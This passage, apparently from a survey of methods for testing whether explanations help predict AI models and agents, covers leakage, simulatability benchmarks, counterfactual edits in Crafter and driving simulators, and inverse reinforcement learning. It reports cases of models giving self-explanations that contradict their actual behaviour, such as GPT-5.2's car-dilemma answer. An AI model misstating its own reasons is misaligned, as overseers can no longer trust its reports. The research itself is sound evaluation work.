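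### When the explanation gives away the answer

An explanation can improve a forecast by stating the answer, a problem called *leakage*. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied it in models that answered multiple-choice questions. The predictor read the explanation of the answer it had to predict. One question was what runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the choices were passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", so anyone could pick the answer without reading the question.

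That is also how Hase and colleagues detect leakage. They hide the question, show the predictor only the explanation and the choices, and count the item as leaking if it still names the model's answer. By this test, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Leaking is what ordinary explanations do, so throwing out every leaking item would leave very little. Instead, Hase and colleagues work out the mean gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items, and average the two with equal weight:

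adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose 800 leaking items have a gain of 0.15 and the other 200 have a gain of −0.05. The plain gain is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.11. The adjusted score is only 0.05, because it gives equal weight to the non-leaking items, where the explanations made forecasts slightly worse on average.

The adjustment changed the results a great deal. On the commonsense questions, the predictor was right 92.3% of the time with one system's explanations and 90.1% of the time with human ones, but the adjusted scores were −1.3 points for the system and 14.7 for the humans. On the sentence task, the predictor was right 93.7% of the time with another system's explanations, but the adjusted score was −15.8. Accuracy with the explanation is therefore close to useless on its own for comparing explainers.

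The measure also has weaknesses. Three of the researchers did the predictor's job by hand on 600 items, and the automatic test missed about a fifth of the explanations they found to leak. The adjustment reduces the effect of leakage but does not remove it, because an explainer that only restates the answer still earns a gain on every leaking item that the predictor would otherwise have got wrong. If 97% of items leak, the other 3% determine half the score.

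A cleaner method is to ask the predictor only about actions whose explanations it hasn't read. The predictor then uses an explanation of one situation to forecast an action in another, as in the example of the robot today and tomorrow. Later researchers have mostly done this.

### ALMANACS

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) was an early benchmark of this kind. Its targets were two small language models, now obsolete, that answered yes-or-no questions on 12 topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas. Each question came from a template with five blanks, and some of the phrases that filled the blanks appeared only in the test questions, so the predictor had to extrapolate. The benchmark avoided questions with an objectively correct answer, because if a target usually gets calculus right, a calculus lesson will help a predictor forecast its answers even though the lesson contains no information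 about the target.

The predictor, GPT-4, read ten of the target's answers to similar questions, with or without explanations. It then forecast the probability that the target would say yes to a new question. Error was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the forecast equals the target's own probability of saying yes and rises as the difference between them grows. A perfect predictor can reach zero even if the target is random, so this measure avoids the ceiling on NSG.

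| What GPT-4 read besides the ten answers | Error, Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Error, Vicuna (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| For each answer, a similar question that the target answered differently | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The target's own step-by-step reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The words to which the target paid most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The words that most affected the output, by a method called integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

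No method reliably beat the control with no explanation. On questions about situational awareness, Vicuna's own reasons raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27.

To check whether GPT-4 was simply bad at using explanations, Mills and colleagues tested it on an artificial target, a formula with five weighted inputs. A vague description of which inputs mattered cut the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16, so GPT-4 could evidently use a good explanation. Ten people who made some of the same forecasts for one of the targets got no clear overall benefit from the explanations either. The most likely interpretation is that these explanations contained little of use. But ten previous answers also provide a lot of evidence about a target, so the explanations may have had little to add.

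### What the explanations of 18 newer models added

Mayne and colleagues got a more encouraging result with newer models and a predictor that was given just one previous answer. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Three of the datasets are medical, and the others cover income, employees who leave their jobs, bank marketing and dilemmas for self-driving cars.

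Except in the car dilemmas, each pair comes from two records that differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. The target answers a question about one patient and explains its answer. Five predictor models then forecast its answer about the other patient. Each predictor does this twice, once from the target's original question and answer alone, and once with the explanation added.

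| Target | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

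All 18 targets had a positive gain, with NSG ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest score, but Gemma 3 4B, which is much smaller than the commercial models, had the highest. Letting GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer made little or no difference to their scores.

Mayne and colleagues ran two of the targets repeatedly to find out how much of the shortfall came from randomness. They then scored an ideal predictor that always named the target's most common answer. Its NSG would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Qwen's actual score of 35.6% is therefore 46% of the attainable score, and Gemma's 34.9% is 38%. The raw scores are almost identical, but Gemma behaved more consistently, so its explanations left more predictable behaviour unexplained.

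NSG also varied widely between subjects. Across all targets, it was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and only 6.0% on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so predictors would have done much better without its explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that with equal numbers it was better not to intervene. When the testers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, contrary to its explanation.

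For the ten targets with published figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. These figures are best treated as upper limits, because the definition in the paper's appendix doesn't require any predictor to have been right beforehand, so they can include pairs that all five would have got wrong anyway. Few of these explanations looked like attempts to hide prejudice. In the income questions, highly misleading explanations were about one and a half times as common when the two people differed in education, but no more common when the people differed in race or sex.

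In these experiments, each target model explained its own behavior. The procedure is the same when another model writes the explanation, and scores were only slightly lower in that case.

### How much depends on the predictor

Mayne and colleagues also report the results for each predictor. The last column below follows from their accuracies.

| Predictor | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | NSG |
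|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The two strongest predictors gained about half as many points from the explanations as the others did, presumably because they could already infer some of what the explanations contained. Normalising narrows this difference but doesn't remove it, so an NSG means little unless the tester names the predictor. Rankings depend less on the choice of predictor, since all five put the targets in largely the same order by how useful their explanations were.

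Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a different answer when the question changed. When the target gave the same answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. An explanation could have this effect just by making the target sound confident. A rule that always repeats the target's first answer never makes this mistake and needs no explanation, so its score should appear alongside the others. Placebo explanations are another useful check.

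*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a result that goes against the positive findings. Five predictors, from Gemma-3-12B to the far stronger Opus 4.8, read transcripts of a target's behaviour and forecast how it would respond to altered versions. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model did not improve the forecasts. When the targets were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. That seems plausible, since medical records, unlike transcripts, list the same few features every time, so an explanation that names the important one applies directly to the next patient.

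*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy at predicting the target by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, though people may benefit less than models do. These gains are much bigger than those Mayne and colleagues found, but without explanations the weaker predictor was only 40.5% accurate on one type of question, which is worse than chance. The predictors could decline to guess, so some of the improvement probably came from answering more often.

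In the same study, explanations raised the forecast accuracy of 28 volunteers from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct forecasts out of 700, which could easily be chance. Yet the explanations made the volunteers far more confident, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The model predictor agreed with the volunteers' yes-or-no forecasts only about 60% of the time, so a gain measured with a model is poor evidence of a gain for people.

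### Predictors that already know the task

A predictor may also forecast well because it would have done the same thing as the target. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this with models that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. They chose test texts so that the target was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct category would match the target 50% of the time. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when given only the task and the category names, with none of the target's answers. To do that, they must have given the same wrong answer as the target on at least 40% of the texts it got wrong.

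Explanations did little to improve the predictor's accuracy. One explanation method listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence that a person was not a dentist, and another listed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence that a person was. With either method, the predictor averaged 71.2% on the relevant set of professions. Explicitly telling the predictor to imitate the target generally lowered its score.

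Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0" is meant to make the predictor learn from the explanations, but Poché and colleagues showed that it brings leakage back. They wrote dummy explanations that only revealed the hidden name, for example that Class 0 is "surgeon". These outscored every real method, although they contain nothing about how the target decides. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy in any test with hidden labels, using several predictors, and testing more often on the target's errors. For a game-playing agent, the last recommendation would mean testing more often on the moves where it plays oddly.

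Explanations can also contain information about the task that would help predict any model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of reading-comprehension questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. Reading Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning about one question made GPT-5 mini 24.0 points better at predicting Llama's exact answer to the other. The same reasoning also made it 18.2 points better, on average, at predicting other models' answers. So about three quarters of the gain seems to have come from information about the passage, and at most a quarter from anything particular to Llama.

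In one of Hong and Roth's successful cases, the reasoning included the observation that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question was when that office was founded, so the predictor hardly had to infer anything. Scoring each explanation on several targets, as Hong and Roth did, is an easy way to catch this, because an explanation that is really about one agent should improve predictions of that agent much more than predictions of the others.

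### Which test situations to use

If a test situation is nearly the same as the original, the predictor can repeat the original answer, so the explanation can't improve the prediction. If it is too different, the explanation no longer applies. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, the target answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the target would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a predictor must know what weight the target assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. When Mayne and colleagues let the two records in a pair differ in up to three or five features instead of one, NSG fell steadily. On written questions about social stereotypes, the Qwen and Gemma models that had scored about 35% on the main datasets scored 9.4% and 2.9%.

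Without explanations, the volunteers predicted 82% of answers correctly when the follow-up changed a word like "all" to "some", but 36% when it reversed an assumption behind the original question. A tester could make the same explanations look worthless or valuable by choosing one kind of follow-up over the other, so it's best to decide on the test situations before seeing any explanations.

The most useful form of explanation differs between studies. In the reading-comprehension test, step-by-step reasoning gave gains of 18 to 24 points, while short justifications written after the answer gave 3 to 4. In Hong and Roth's general-knowledge test, the two did about equally well. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' final explanations were more useful than their much longer reasoning. Greater fluency doesn't seem to make explanations more useful. In the reading test, a stock phrase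 quoting the sentence that most influenced the answer gave gains of 10 to 17 points, while a language model's smoother rewriting of the evidence gave about 2.

### Applying the method to agents that act

All the targets in this section answer questions or label texts, one at a time. None acts over many steps in an environment that its own actions change. The positive results are therefore evidence about explaining single answers, and they don't establish that explanations help predict what a robot or software agent will do over a long run.

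The arithmetic also works for such agents, but the tester has more choices to make. In MountainCar, a tester could start the car from a new position and ask the predictor for the next 50 actions. If the predictor gets the third action wrong, its estimate of the car's position will soon be wrong too, and later errors may have nothing to do with the explanation. Giving the predictor the car's real position at every step avoids this, but then a rule that repeats the last action is so accurate that an explanation can add little. Steps from the same run are also far from independent. A thousand steps from ten runs may be closer to ten pieces of evidence than to a thousand, and a margin of error that treats the steps as independent will be much too narrow.

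It makes more sense to count decisions. For the delivery robot, the tester would ignore the thousands of wheel commands and score one forecast per trip of whether the robot takes the long or the short corridor. The test would cover a few hundred mornings with different mixtures of ramps and crowds.

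## Testing an explanation's claims in edited situations

A tester could check any explanation of the robot's behavior against a few hundred mornings of deliveries, but most of those mornings may have little to do with the reason the explainer gave. The tester can also start from the explanation and set up situations that could show it to be wrong.

Suppose the explainer writes that the robot took the long corridor because it avoids people, and that it would have waited if the long corridor had been closed. For each of these two claims, the tester edits the original situation and writes down the action the claim predicts. The tester then runs the robot's software on the edited situation and compares the resulting action with the prediction.

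| Claim | Edit | Predicted action | Actual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| It avoids people | Remove the crowd | Short corridor | Short corridor |
| It would wait if the long corridor were closed | Close the long corridor | Wait | Short corridor, through the crowd |

One of the two predictions holds. A language model usually splits the explanation into claims and works out what each one predicts, so its mistakes affect the score.

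### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defined two measures for tests of this kind and studied models that explained their own answers. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered the opposite.

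*Precision* is how often such expectations turn out right:

precision = implied answers that the model gives ÷ questions with an implied answer

If the explanation implies nothing about a question, that question drops out of the calculation. *Generality* is how varied the remaining questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of these questions

One of their measures of similarity is the number of words two questions share, divided by the number of different words in both, ignoring words like "is" and "the". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three words out of six, so their similarity is 0.5. This measures how varied the wording is, not how many questions the explanation settles, so an explanation that settles only two very different questions would get a high score for variety. For an agent, it seems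 more useful to report *coverage*, the share of situations on a prepared list for which the explanation implies an action.

Annotators disagreed about what an explanation implied. When a model's explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, some thought it implied an answer to a question about turtles and sharks, and others didn't. Chen and colleagues told them to count an answer only if it followed from the explanation plus common knowledge. Agreement was still only moderate on general-knowledge questions, and weaker on a second task, in which the model picks the better of two replies to a post.

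GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on the general-knowledge questions and 92% to 93% on the replies, and GPT-3.5's scored about six points lower. Guessing would score 50%. Both models are long obsolete. As a check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure does detect bad explanations.

They found almost no correlation (0.01) between an explanation's precision and its plausibility rating, although the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.39. Training a model to write explanations that people like would therefore not necessarily make the explanations more precise. Precision and generality were also uncorrelated.

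Precision, unlike normalised simulatability gain, doesn't include a comparison with a predictor that hasn't read the explanation, so a high score may not be due to the explanation at all.

### Three policies in Crafter

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* applies the same idea to agents that act. It introduces a benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, and a method for writing explanations, FAX. In the game Crafter, an agent gathers materials, makes tools, sleeps and deals with monsters. The researchers trained three policies with different rewards. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for progress towards diamonds, Item Hoarder gets extra reward for a larger inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. An explainer that knows only how people normally play Crafter should struggle to explain all three.

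The policies receive a map of their surroundings, nine squares by seven, along with their inventory, health and a few other facts. An editing tool presents this input as 104 named features, which a tester can change before running the policy again.

Each of the benchmark's 41 scenarios has a policy, a state and a question. The last two columns show the average faithfulness scores for a language model with no tools and for FAX.

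| Question type | Scenarios | Example | No tools | FAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 10 | Why does it craft a pickaxe instead of a sword? | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| What if | 11 | Would it act differently with an empty inventory? | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | 10 | When will it sleep? | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Plan | 10 | What will it do in future? | 0.17 | 0.48 |

To score an explanation, a language model called the evaluator reads it and writes five hypotheses. Each contains a claim from the explanation, an edit to the state, and the action the policy should then take. A program makes the edit and runs the policy, and the hypothesis counts as correct only if the policy picks exactly that action. The faithfulness score is the share of the five that are correct, so it is a form of precision. With three explanations per scenario, there were 615 hypotheses per method.

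### Following one claim through FAX

FAX first plans which tools to use, runs them and drafts an explanation. Two of its four tools, the state editor and a search for a similar state in which the policy would choose differently, run the policy itself. Of the other two, one estimates which features contributed to a decision and the other picks out important moments in a run. These last two can suggest a reason, but FAX doesn't count their results as proof.

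In the paper's example, the claim in the draft is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. This seems plausible because an agent in Crafter needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron. FAX checks where the claim came from. If it came from an estimate or the language model's general knowledge, it needs to be tested, and FAX can use up to three tool calls to test it.

One possible test is to remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent makes the pickaxe anyway, FAX labels the claim refuted and removes or rewrites it. If the agent does something else, as the claim predicts, FAX labels the claim corroborated and can keep it. If the edit is invalid or the result is ambiguous, FAX labels the claim inconclusive and either omits it or states it as uncertain.

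This one edit is not enough to refute the claim. The agent sees only nearby squares, and it may be making the pickaxe for iron it expects to find later. Removing the visible iron wouldn't remove that reason. A useful second edit would put plenty of iron in the agent's inventory, because an agent that wants the pickaxe to mine iron should then need the pickaxe less.

### What the testing added

The table gives average scores for all the methods. The evaluator rated fluency from the text alone.

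| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tool outputs, with no language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model with no tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model free to use tools | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX's plan, tools and draft, without testing | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, followed by general reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Every method that used a language model scored between 0.95 and 0.99 for fluency on every type of question, so fluency was useless for telling a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one.

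Revision alone does not explain FAX's lead. For the reflection row, a language model started from the same drafts as FAX and considered which parts to keep, revise or remove, but ran no tests. When the researchers scored all the versions together, the original drafts and the reflected versions both got 0.18, while FAX got 0.40. FAX beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios. Rereading its own explanation evidently does not let a model discover that the policy behaves differently.

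The same FAX explanations scored 0.46 in the main run and 0.40 in this one, where the evaluator had written different hypotheses. With a smaller evaluator, FAX scored 0.28 and the raw tool outputs scored 0.17, so FAX's lead fell from 0.26 to 0.11. FAX still came first, but the absolute scores depend heavily on which evaluator writes the tests.

Even at 0.46, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The evaluator sometimes writes a bad edit or predicts an action that doesn't follow from the claim, so a wrong prediction doesn't always mean the statement was false. The paper gives no score for a simple baseline, such as always predicting that the policy will repeat its original action after the edit.

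It's also unclear how much of the gain came from testing claims and how much from running the policy more often. If an explanation reports what happened after a particular edit, the evaluator can reuse that edit as a test whose answer is already known. In separate experiments on tables of data, the researchers gave such copied edits 0.3 of the normal credit, but they describe no such discount for Crafter. They acknowledge that they ran no control in which an ordinary agent got the same number of extra runs without aiming them at specific claims.

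The paper lists other limits. No people tried to predict the policies from the explanations. The same language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote and scored the explanations, and the smaller evaluator came from the same model family. The tests came from the explanations, so different explanations had different tests. FAX also uses many more tokens (word fragments), about 38,700 per question compared with 14,900 without the testing stage.

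### Questioning a driving simulator

FAX edits one moment and checks the next action. In traffic, the effects of an edit depend on what several drivers do over the following seconds, so the tester has to simulate those seconds. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called AXIS, in which the explainer runs the tests before it writes its answer.

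The explainer mostly uses two commands. "Remove" takes a vehicle out of the scene from the start. "What if" makes a vehicle follow a chosen manoeuvre, such as staying in its lane, from a chosen moment. The simulator returns what all the vehicles did and how well the vehicle in question did on measures such as safety and efficiency. The explainer can also add a vehicle or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time. It writes a provisional explanation after each test and has up to ten rounds, but stopped after about five on average.

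In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, so vehicle 0 moves into the left lane. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 explained that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space, which gets the reason backwards. With the simulator, it correctly explained that vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid being slowed down by vehicle 1.

The two commands provide evidence for different claims. Removing vehicle 1 shows whether the lane change depended on that vehicle. Making vehicle 0 stay in its lane shows that it would have had to slow down. This fits the claim that vehicle 0 changed lanes to keep its speed, but it is weaker evidence, because the lane change may have avoided several bad outcomes and only one of them may have influenced the planner's choice.

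The researchers used ten scenarios, up to three questions per scenario and five language models. Another language model, Claude 3.5, read each explanation and predicted the vehicle's goal and next action. In a preprint of the same paper, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) specify that Claude chose from four options, so random guessing would score 25%. With no explanation, Claude got 56% of goals and 53% of actions right.

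| Explainer | Goal, no simulator | Goal, AXIS | Action, no simulator | Action, AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

For four of the five models, explanations written without the simulator made the predictor slightly worse at naming the goal than it was with no explanation. GPT-4.1 was the exception. AXIS improved goal prediction for every model except DeepSeek-R1, which stayed at 50%. Action prediction got worse for three models. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned so many causes that they confused the predictor.

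These differences are less impressive than they look. The percentages are all consistent with 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's 14-point improvement amounts to three questions. Only Llama's improvement on actions, from about 6 correct answers to 14, is large for a sample of this size. The researchers also scored the AXIS explanation from whichever round Claude had rated best for quality and correctness, while the condition without the simulator had only one explanation to score. This selection favors AXIS and makes its improvement in rated correctness, which appeared for all five models, particularly hard to interpret.

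AXIS did badly when the cause was unusual. In two scenarios, a driver behaved irrationally, and the explainers mostly ignored this. They seemed to assume that everyone drives sensibly and never used the simulator to test irrational driving, so it could not help them identify the cause. In three scenarios, some vehicles were hidden from view. The prompt included a warning about hidden vehicles, but the explainers either missed them or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden.

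### Necessary or sufficient

If the lane change disappears when vehicle 1 does, vehicle 1 was *necessary* for it. A different test keeps vehicle 1 and removes the other possible causes. If the lane change still happens, vehicle 1 was *sufficient*. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran both tests on the same explanations. They define the scores for a factor as follows:

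necessity = share of trials in which changing only this factor changes the decision

sufficiency = share of trials in which keeping this factor and removing the others preserves the decision

The delivery robot example shows how much the two can differ. On the original morning, the short corridor has a ramp and a crowd, and all four robots below take the long way.

| Robot's rule | Necessity of the crowd | Sufficiency of the crowd |
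|---|---|---|
| Avoids people | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids ramps | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids people and also avoids ramps | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids only ramps with people on them | 1 | 0 |

The third robot's action again has multiple sufficient causes, so "it took the long corridor because of the crowd" fails the necessity test despite being true. FAX uses a necessity test, labeling a claim refuted when removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the action unchanged, so it could reject a true reason whenever the agent had another sufficient reason. Running both tests avoids this and also identifies the fourth robot, for which the crowd matters only in combination with the ramp.

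Pawar and colleagues tested eight models and settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In one task, the model matched a client to one of 13 financial advisers, using 18 facts about the client. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt that contained three or four suspicious passages. After each decision, the model named three factors as the most influential. The models explained their own decisions, but the same tests would work if a separate model explained them.

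The models' rankings of their reasons agreed only partly with the measured effects. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average for the advisers was about 0.35 on both tests. For the risky prompts, it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. The models sometimes left out a factor that scored higher than the weakest one they mentioned. This happened in 58% of adviser decisions under either test, and for the prompts in 26% of cases under necessity and 9% under sufficiency. The models cited jailbreak attempts (efforts to get round a chatbot's restrictions) more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating.

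The 58% figure is a harsh summary of the adviser results because it compares the strongest of 15 unmentioned factors with the weakest of the three cited, and each score comes from only three trials. The three cited factors averaged a necessity of 0.58, and the three strongest unmentioned factors averaged 0.56. So the models left out factors about as important as those they named, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the list being complete. FAX's evaluator would not detect these omissions, because it tests only what the explanation claims.

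### Choosing the test situations

Tests that start from an explanation's claims are relevant to it, but they also give the explainer some control over how hard they are. "The robot responds to its surroundings" implies no particular action, so Chen and colleagues' precision measure would not cover it. FAX's evaluator has to write five hypotheses whatever the explanation contains, so a vague explanation is more likely to get a poor score based on the evaluator's guesses. But an explainer could still score well on FAX by making only a few obvious claims, such as that the robot won't take a corridor with a locked door.

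The FAX paper recommends reading the faithfulness score together with a rating of informativeness, but that rating is a weak safeguard. The evaluator is told to judge how useful the explanation would seem for predicting future behaviour and to ignore whether it is correct. The language model with no tools scored 0.85 on this rating, compared with 0.90 for FAX.

Testing every explainer on the same situations, chosen before anyone reads the explanations, makes their scores comparable. Suppose the tester prepares 200 mornings on which the robot must choose between two corridors. Explainer A's explanation implies a route on 40 mornings and is right on 38 of them, a precision of 95%. Explainer B's implies a route on 160 and is right on 128, a precision of 80%. If the predictor tosses a coin whenever the explanation implies nothing, it will be right on about 118 mornings with A's explanation and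 148 with B's. B's explanation is more useful if the tester cares about all 200 mornings, but A's is better if a wrong expectation would do serious harm.

A fixed set of situations may never test the reason an explanation gives. If an explainer claims that the robot avoids ramps when it carries liquids, 200 mornings of carrying parcels won't test that claim. One of Hong and Roth's volunteers had a similar problem. The explanation assumed that "all conditions align" for a dealer to buy a Boeing 737-800, but the follow-up question changed a condition, and the volunteer couldn't tell how the model would answer.

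Chen and colleagues compared a program that edited questions without seeing the explanations with language models that had read them. The explanations implied an answer to 56% of the program's questions, almost as many as the 59% for the models' questions. But the program's questions were much more alike, with a generality of 0.34 compared with 0.66, so they mostly tested small variations on the original question.

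There is a case for scoring each explanation on both a fixed set of edits and a pool of edits derived from every explainer's claims. An explainer that makes only safe claims would then also be tested on the situations that its rivals' claims made relevant. The FAX paper suggests adding a fixed set of states that don't depend on the explanation.

### Impossible situations

An edit can also create a situation that the agent would never meet. One of the Crafter questions is whether a policy would make a wooden pickaxe again if the one in its inventory disappeared. Tools in Crafter don't wear out or get lost, so this can't happen in the game. The policy's input also includes a record of its achievements, and unless the editor changes that too, the input will show that the policy has made a pickaxe but doesn't have one. The policy never met such a state in training, so the action it chooses may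 reveal little about why it acts as it does in normal play.

Under FAX's instructions, a test is inconclusive if the edited state is impossible or the edit changes several meaningful things at once. But someone has to notice these problems, and the evaluator that writes the scoring hypotheses can make the same mistake.

Blanking out information causes a similar problem. To measure sufficiency, Pawar and colleagues kept one fact about a client and marked the other 17 as unknown. A model may respond to such a sparse profile by choosing a popular adviser by default, and the result then reflects how the model handles missing data. To measure necessity, they replaced a fact with a very different but valid value, such as an age from the other end of the scale. This keeps the profile complete but can produce an unlikely client, because the other facts stay the same.

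The size of the edit also matters. When Pawar and colleagues replaced the top-ranked risk in a prompt with text from a contrasting category, the rating changed 71% of the time. Replacing it with another example of the same risk still changed the rating 31% of the time. Much of the apparent effect of a reason may therefore be sensitivity to wording. Testers can measure this by including edits that should make no difference, such as swapping the robot's crowd for a different crowd of the same size.

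A simulator such as the one in AXIS avoids some impossible states, because every scene is governed by the road layout and the vehicles' planners. But removing a vehicle at the start of a scene can change what follows, including the behaviour of vehicles unrelated to the explanation. And if the simulated drivers only approximate the real ones, an explanation can pass every test in the simulator and still be wrong about the real car.

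If there are many recordings, the tester can look for real situations that already differ in the right way, such as a morning with the ramp but no crowd. The robot's behaviour on that morning is realistic, but real mornings differ in other ways too. If the corridor was empty because of a holiday, the holiday itself might have changed the robot's route.

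## Telling apart agents that act alike for different reasons

Suppose a tester has run the delivery robot's software in every situation it could face. The tester knows the robot's whole policy, can predict every trip, and can check any claim about which features of a situation affect what the robot does. But the tester still doesn't know the robot's goal, because different goals can produce exactly the same policy.

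### One policy, many rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its actions. In an early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more. Usually many different rewards do, a difficulty they called degeneracy.

*Learning from humans*, The Gradient's 2018 introduction to inverse reinforcement learning, points out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. All policies then receive the same total reward, so all are optimal. Any other constant reward has the same effect, provided the agent can't change how long a run lasts. In MountainCar, the agent can end the run by reaching the flag. The reward is minus one on every step, so reaching the flag sooner gives a higher total.

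Ng and Russell's exact condition is short. Call the agent's chosen action in each state action 1. The policy is optimal if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state, P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. The condition is met when a single departure from the policy never leads, on average, to states with a higher expected total. Setting R to zero satisfies the condition, and so does doubling any R that already satisfies it.

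Among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those that are small and mostly zero and that make the agent's action much better than the next best one. These tie-breakers are sensible, but they come from the researcher and are not evidence about the agent. A language model does much the same when it picks the neatest goal consistent with a trajectory.

An agent that varies its choices reveals a little more about its reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that choose better actions more often but not always. With a constant reward, such an agent would choose every action equally often, so a robot that takes the long corridor on 70% of mornings can't have a constant reward. But many other rewards still fit. In a world with n states and k actions, a reward that depends on both consists of n × k numbers. The policy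 provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. With 100 states and three actions, that leaves 100 of the 300 reward numbers free.

Cao and colleagues also showed what the freedom consists of. Every reward f that fits a policy π has the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where λ sets how random the agent is, T gives the chance of reaching each next state s′, and the sum runs over those states. The function v is how much the agent values being in each state, and it can be anything at all. An observer who sees only the policy can't tell whether the agent likes an action for its own sake or for where it leads.

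### Moving the charger

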